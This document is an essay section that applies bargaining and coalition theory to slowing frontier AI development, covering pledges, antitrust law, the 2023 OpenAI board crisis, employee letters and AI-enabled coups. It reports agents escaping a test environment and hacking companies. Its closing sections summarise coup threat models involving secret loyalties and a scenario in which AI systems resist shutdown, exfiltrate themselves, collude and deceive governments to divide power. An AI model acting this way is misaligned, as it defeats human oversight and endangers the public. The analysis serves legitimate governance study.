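It isn't clear who has promised to follow the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories, citing the BBC. The Ditchley Foundation lists them only as participants. A scenario writer should treat the principles as evidence that competitors will meet and agree on wording, and wouldn't need to explain why a company that endorsed them was still racing.

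### Voluntary pledges with penalties

A voluntary agreement could require more if breaking it had consequences. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates developers who choose between safe work and faster, unsafe work. Developers can pledge to work safely, and a pledge takes effect only if the other side also makes one. A penalty then slows the development of anyone who breaks the pledge, but developers who never pledge are not punished.

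When unsafe work in the simulation is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and carries a 33% to 78% risk of disaster, developers would be better off if they all worked safely, but competition leads them to work unsafely. In that range, pledges with penalties produce more safe behaviour than penalties alone. Below 33%, the simulation treats risk-taking as good for the group, and the pledges allow it to continue.

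That last result depends on counting a disaster only as a loss to the developer who took the risk. Few people outside the industry would accept a 30% chance of disaster on those terms. Punishing broken promises is still a useful idea, because a company may be more willing to sign a pledge if it can choose when to join. The most obvious gap in the current proposals is the lack of any stated consequence for a lab that signs and then races.

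### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests, for example by keeping out competitors. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks applied the term to Amodei's November plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unenthusiastic response to Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

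Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can help, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, so it had a lot to gain from rules that preserved its position.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports the warning that big technology companies shouldn't be trusted to regulate themselves. Amodei responds to this concern by calling for a law. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and has adopted some of the proposed rules before being required to.

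This is a better answer to Karpf than to Sacks, because a law can also favour large companies. If complying with a rule costs $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.2% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $500 million spends 20%. The large company might welcome such a rule even if it did nothing for safety.

The details of a rule are better evidence of regulatory capture than the motives of the person proposing it. A limit that applies only to the most capable models, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, holds back the leaders and lets smaller companies catch up, whereas a costly licence for every developer helps the leaders stay ahead. Amodei's waiting period would mostly affect the leaders if the law exempted companies well behind them. Without that exemption, Sacks would have a stronger case for calling it capture.

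### How antitrust law bears on an agreement

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the justification, and individuals can go to prison for them. For many other agreements, courts weigh the harms to competition against the benefits.

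AI companies that jointly delayed their models to prevent a catastrophe might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful.

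Regulators have also punished companies for slowing technical progress. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. A lab that regretted joining a secret pacing agreement could likewise escape a fine by reporting it.

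This suspicion is reasonable. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company's own progress raises its profit more than its rival's progress lowers it. If the two numbers in the example are swapped, so that α is 0.3 and β is 0.5, the companies earn more by slowing down together even if AI is perfectly safe. They could enforce the slowdown with the same threat to start racing again. An outsider who saw only the agreement couldn't tell whether its purpose was safety or profit.

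Even when AI is dangerous, the most profitable agreement may not be the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that two sufficiently patient companies in the middle region can sometimes each earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Regulators would therefore have reason to check what an agreement requires, as well as whether the companies keep to it.

The legal risk varies greatly with what the companies do together. This table describes the position under US law in general terms.

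| Action | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| A company slows down on its own | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies jointly ask Congress for a law | Low, because the courts protect lobbying |
| Companies share information about dangerous flaws | Usually low if they leave out prices and release plans |
| Companies adopt a common safety standard | Moderate; it depends on whom the standard excludes |
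| Companies agree on release dates or capability limits | High without legal protection |
| Companies obey a limit set by federal law | Low |

The US government could reduce the antitrust risk. The Justice Department can say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but that wouldn't stop a customer or smaller competitor from suing. The 1984 law that helped SEMATECH protects joint research, not agreements to hold back products. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress could also pass an exemption for pacing. None of these would bind European regulators.

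A merger would avoid the problem with an agreement, since a single company can choose its own pace. But the Clayton Act bars mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would be an obvious one to challenge. Joining xAI to SpaceX was easier to justify because xAI mainly built AI and SpaceX mainly built rockets and satellites.

Without a new law, leading American labs could plausibly announce similar safety measures one after another, share warnings and lobby together. A binding joint limit on capability is much less likely, and Congress would probably have to act first. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the chances of a law, but President Trump could veto it.

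## Coalitions of units inside governments and companies

Company leaders can announce a slowdown, but researchers, boards and officials would have to carry it out. Some of them may agree more with their counterparts elsewhere than with their own superiors. A safety team that loses an argument about a launch date may have an ally in a rival's safety team, because it is easier to ask for a month of testing if the competitor is taking a month too. Units also ally across organisations to get information their superiors don't pass on, or to win outside support in a fight over money or authority. For example, lab heads teamed up in the games run by Avin and colleagues.

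### Agencies that cooperate across borders

Keohane and Nye (1974), in *Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations*, studied how parts of different governments deal directly with each other without control or close guidance from cabinets or chief executives. They found such dealings more likely when officials know each other personally and when departments of the same government want different things. International organisations can encourage these dealings by bringing together officials with similar interests.

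Two cases they cite come from the United Nations. Staff of its Food and Agriculture Organization worked with African governments to block a decision by the organization's director to move two offices. An inquiry also found that ministers of agriculture and education used the UN agencies in their fields to argue for policies that contradicted their own governments' policy towards the UN.

A small state can benefit when a large one is divided. Keohane and Nye note that Spain had a fairly unified policy in talks over American military bases while American agencies disagreed with each other, which partly made up for Spain's weakness. A Gulf state that wants American chips could benefit in the same way if the Commerce Department favoured the sale and the Pentagon opposed it.

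The closest AI equivalent is cooperation between government testing bodies. In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the center's staff have begun reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the center's independence. British testers may share less if they expect their findings to reach the president's advisers. Agencies can probably keep exchanging test methods under closer supervision, but they could hardly jointly oppose a launch that the White House wanted.

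### Deals that need approval at home

Units can also affect a coalition that their leaders negotiate. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a game in which leaders face foreign governments at one table and legislators, ministries and interest groups at another. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home a *win-set*. Approval can mean a vote or the cooperation of an army or a trade union, so dictatorships have win-sets too.

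Opposition at home helps a negotiator get better terms unless it makes agreement impossible. Suppose the US and China are negotiating a pause in training larger models, and China wants a longer pause than the US does. If the US negotiators could get up to eight months approved and China needs at least four, they can agree on any length from four to eight months. But if the pause requires a treaty, 34 of the 100 senators can block it. If those senators would accept no more than five months, the range shrinks to between four and five, which suits the US. If they would accept no more than three, there is no deal.

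A leader may also make a sincere promise and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls *involuntary defection*. In much the same way, the McMahon Act stopped the United States from keeping its promises to share atomic research with Britain. Inspections don't protect against this because nobody planned to cheat, so a partner has to find out who else must agree to the promise.

Disagreement within a country can make an international agreement easier to reach. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of those whose approval is needed would accept only agreement A, another 45% would accept only agreement B, and the remaining 10% prefer B but would accept either. Both A and B can get 55% approval, so the negotiator can agree to whichever the foreign side prefers. If 90% would accept only A, only A could pass.

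A government may also have allies inside the government it is negotiating with. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan to aim for 7% growth, and the US to free its oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted what the other countries were demanding. American negotiators invited other countries to press them harder on oil. The governments carried out almost all of the package. Putnam can't prove that these minorities would have lost without the summit, but Congress had resisted freeing oil prices under three presidents. An American official who wants mandatory incident reporting could likewise encourage Britain to demand it during its G20 presidency.

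### How OpenAI's staff and Microsoft beat the board

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal authority to do this. Within five days they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had removed him were leaving the board.

| Side | What it could threaten | What limited the threat |
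|---|---|---|
| Board | To keep Altman out, even if the company collapsed | It couldn't run OpenAI without staff |
| Staff | To resign together; more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter | They needed an employer with enough chips |
| Microsoft | To hire Altman and the staff, and to hold back computing power and money | It had no board seat and had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI |

Microsoft announced on 20 November that it would hire Altman to lead a new research team, and the staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. This promise made their threat to leave believable, because without it they might have scattered among several companies. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's existing models, but without the staff it would have had few of the people who could build the next ones.

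Invented numbers can illustrate how weak the board was. Suppose the board, the staff and Microsoft are worth 100 together, the staff and Microsoft 80, the board and the staff 30, and the board and Microsoft 10. The board's Shapley value is then about 13, and no stable division gives it more than 20. The board reportedly looked for another partner by asking Anthropic about a merger, but Anthropic declined.

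The staff had mixed motives for signing the letter. They were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. The growing number of signatures also pressured those who hadn't signed. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, signed three days after the dismissal. The coalition largely ended once it achieved its single aim. Microsoft received a non-voting observer's seat on the new board and gave it up in July 2024.

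### The employees' letter of July 2026

Pacing an industry requires support at several companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that nobody wanted to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't call for a slowdown yet.

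SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 a few days later. The timing probably helped attract signatories. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI had revealed the incident involving Hugging Face a week earlier, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

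The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, cites a count that compares early signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, while SpaceX was notably absent. These shares are far smaller than the roughly 91% of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023, and this time the signatories made no threats. But they included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also notes that senior executives signed.

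OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter almost immediately. By mid-September the heads of several developers were backing a slowdown, and Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) was assessing their commitments. The letter may have made it easier for leaders to back a slowdown by showing them that their own researchers would accept one, or in Putnam's terms, by widening their win-sets. The letter can't fully explain their support, because Anthropic had already called for a global pause mechanism in June. The US and China have since agreed to talk about superintelligence, but nothing reported from their talks amounts to the effort the signatories requested.

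Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger of human extinction. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. The milder wording was probably the right choice, since one purpose of such a letter is to let people find out who agrees with them. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows others are worried and knows that the others know it too. A later letter that makes a real threat could build on that common knowledge.

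Leaders can easily ignore staff who only make requests, unless the leaders already want to agree. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that, in an earlier letter, nearly 1,000 people urged the two companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure for looser limits on military AI. OpenAI still signed a contract for classified systems.

### A founders' coalition in Anthropic's rules

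Founders can make a coalition more durable by writing it into a company's rules. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026) describes the structure Anthropic disclosed in October when it filed to go public. A trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, one special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

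The other shareholders together hold 49.9% of the votes, so on those questions their Shapley value is zero however much they invest. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing voting control. Their wealth would then depend less on the share price, which might make them more willing to accept a costly slowdown but would also give investors less influence over them.

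The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the joint company for 90 days. Four can therefore leave without ending it, but a fifth departure starts the 90-day period. If each founder had an independent 10% chance of leaving every year and nobody rejoined, the chance that at least five had left would be about 11% after five years and 53% after ten. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended. Anyone writing a scenario in which the trust and the founders fall out needs to know who can amend that power, because those people could decide the dispute.

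### Seizing power with fewer people

OpenAI's board lost because it couldn't replace 700 people. Axios reports that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. As models do more of the work, leaders have less to fear from resignations, although research involves more than code.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply this reasoning to governments. A ruler or a group of plotters has always needed soldiers to fight and officials to administer, and those people can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that could do the same jobs might not refuse. The paper describes three dangers:

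- A head of state or company openly deploys AI systems that obey only that person.
- Someone builds a secret loyalty into AI systems, which could pass it on when they help to train their successors.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, sets out *selectorate theory*. The theory distinguishes the *selectorate*, everyone with a say in choosing the leader, from the *winning coalition*, the supporters the leader needs to stay in power. A leader with a small winning coalition can buy its loyalty with private rewards, while one with a large coalition does better to provide things that benefit everyone, such as security and roads.

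Suppose a ruler needs 10,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000. A supporter who helps a challenger win has a one-in-ten chance of a place in the new coalition. Even if the challenger split the whole budget among 10,000 supporters, the expected reward for switching would be 1/100,000 of the budget. The ruler can match that for all 10,000 current supporters with 10% of the budget. If AI reduced the number of supporters needed to 100, matching the offer would take only 0.1%. This simple version ignores anything the challenger pays before taking power, but it shows why a ruler who needs fewer people can treat the rest worse.

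Drawing partly on interviews with people involved in Ghana's coups, Singh (2014) argues in *Seizing Power* that officers mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another. A coup therefore succeeds when officers expect others to join it, which is why plotters rush to seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Senior officers succeed more often than junior ones because they can more easily make victory seem certain.

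If Singh is right, AI forces could change the outcome of a coup without replacing the army. Suppose a country has 100 military units, and each joins a coup if it expects at least 40 others to join. Plotters who visibly control 30 robotic units need only convince the rest that 10 more will join. Davidson and colleagues similarly note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stayed out.

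Robots may be enough to seize a capital, but governing a country takes many more people. Someone has to run power stations, repair machines and collect taxes, and a general strike could stop much of this work. This objection is strong in 2026 because robots can do only a little of the work. It will weaken as robots improve, and a ruler might need the public's cooperation only until robots can do the work instead.

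Courts, legislatures and foreign governments could also resist. They would do best to act early, because a court ruling may have little effect on a ruler whose forces never disobey. For example, they could refuse to buy military systems that take orders from one person.

Rival AI systems are a more promising check. Three American companies have models of similar ability, and open-weight models are about three months behind, so no small group can expect exclusive access for long. But three months could be decisive if AI improves quickly, and a rival's model helps only if someone is already using it for defence. A government that merged the leading labs would remove much of this protection. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend giving several independent bodies access to the most capable systems, training those systems to refuse to help with coups, and auditing them for secret loyalties.

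### AI systems as coalition members

An AI system that follows a plotter's orders is a resource, like a tank. It becomes a possible member of a coalition once it has aims of its own and can bargain for them. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines how this might happen in 2027. Its main assumptions are:

- Three American companies are within a month of one another, and a Chinese company is about six months behind.
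- AI research speeds up dramatically once AI systems do it.
- The leading American model, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with its developer's and resists being shut down.
- Alignment, meaning getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, is somewhat easier than in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. One American model, Elara-3, turns out to be aligned.
- The US government is fairly competent, and AI systems are very good at persuading people.

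Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself so that it can reach Deep-1, a Chinese model that also has its own goals. The two merge into one organisation of hundreds of thousands of copies. Neither can seize power alone, so neither gains by betraying the other. After the US shuts it down, Agent-4 offers its services to other governments without telling them all of its plans. More than a dozen accept because they fear dependence on the US.

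Agent-4 and the Chinese model, now called Deep-2, then threaten war and make a deal with Elara-3. Deep-2 will get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the US and its allies. To enforce the deal, the three design a new system, Consensus-1, to run on most of the world's AI chips. This could solve the commitment problem, because no party could later overpower Consensus-1. Until enough new chips are ready, the world has to shut down about 90% of its AI computing power.

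The division seems generous to the weaker side. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over at only 10%. If Elara-3's side had a 90% chance of winning a war and valued every part of space equally, it should accept a quarter only if war would destroy about 72% of what it won. AI Futures Project attributes the concession to Elara-3's aversion to deaths and to the risk of losing everything.

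Agent-4 and Deep-2 also avoid bargaining at home, which Putnam calls the second table, by telling their host governments only about a public arms-control treaty. Elara-3, by contrast, tells the White House about the whole bargain. China's leaders approve the treaty without knowing that their negotiator has betrayed them, and later lose power. If an AI system negotiates for a government in a scenario, it needs a separate row from that government, and the writer has to decide how officials would check what it had agreed to.

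The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, finds the scenario's events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". The scenario's main author thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed, and wrote it as holding largely because that was easier to model. Real systems have so far shown only some of the abilities the scenario requires. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, which is much less than bargaining with another developer's AI and keeping the agreement.
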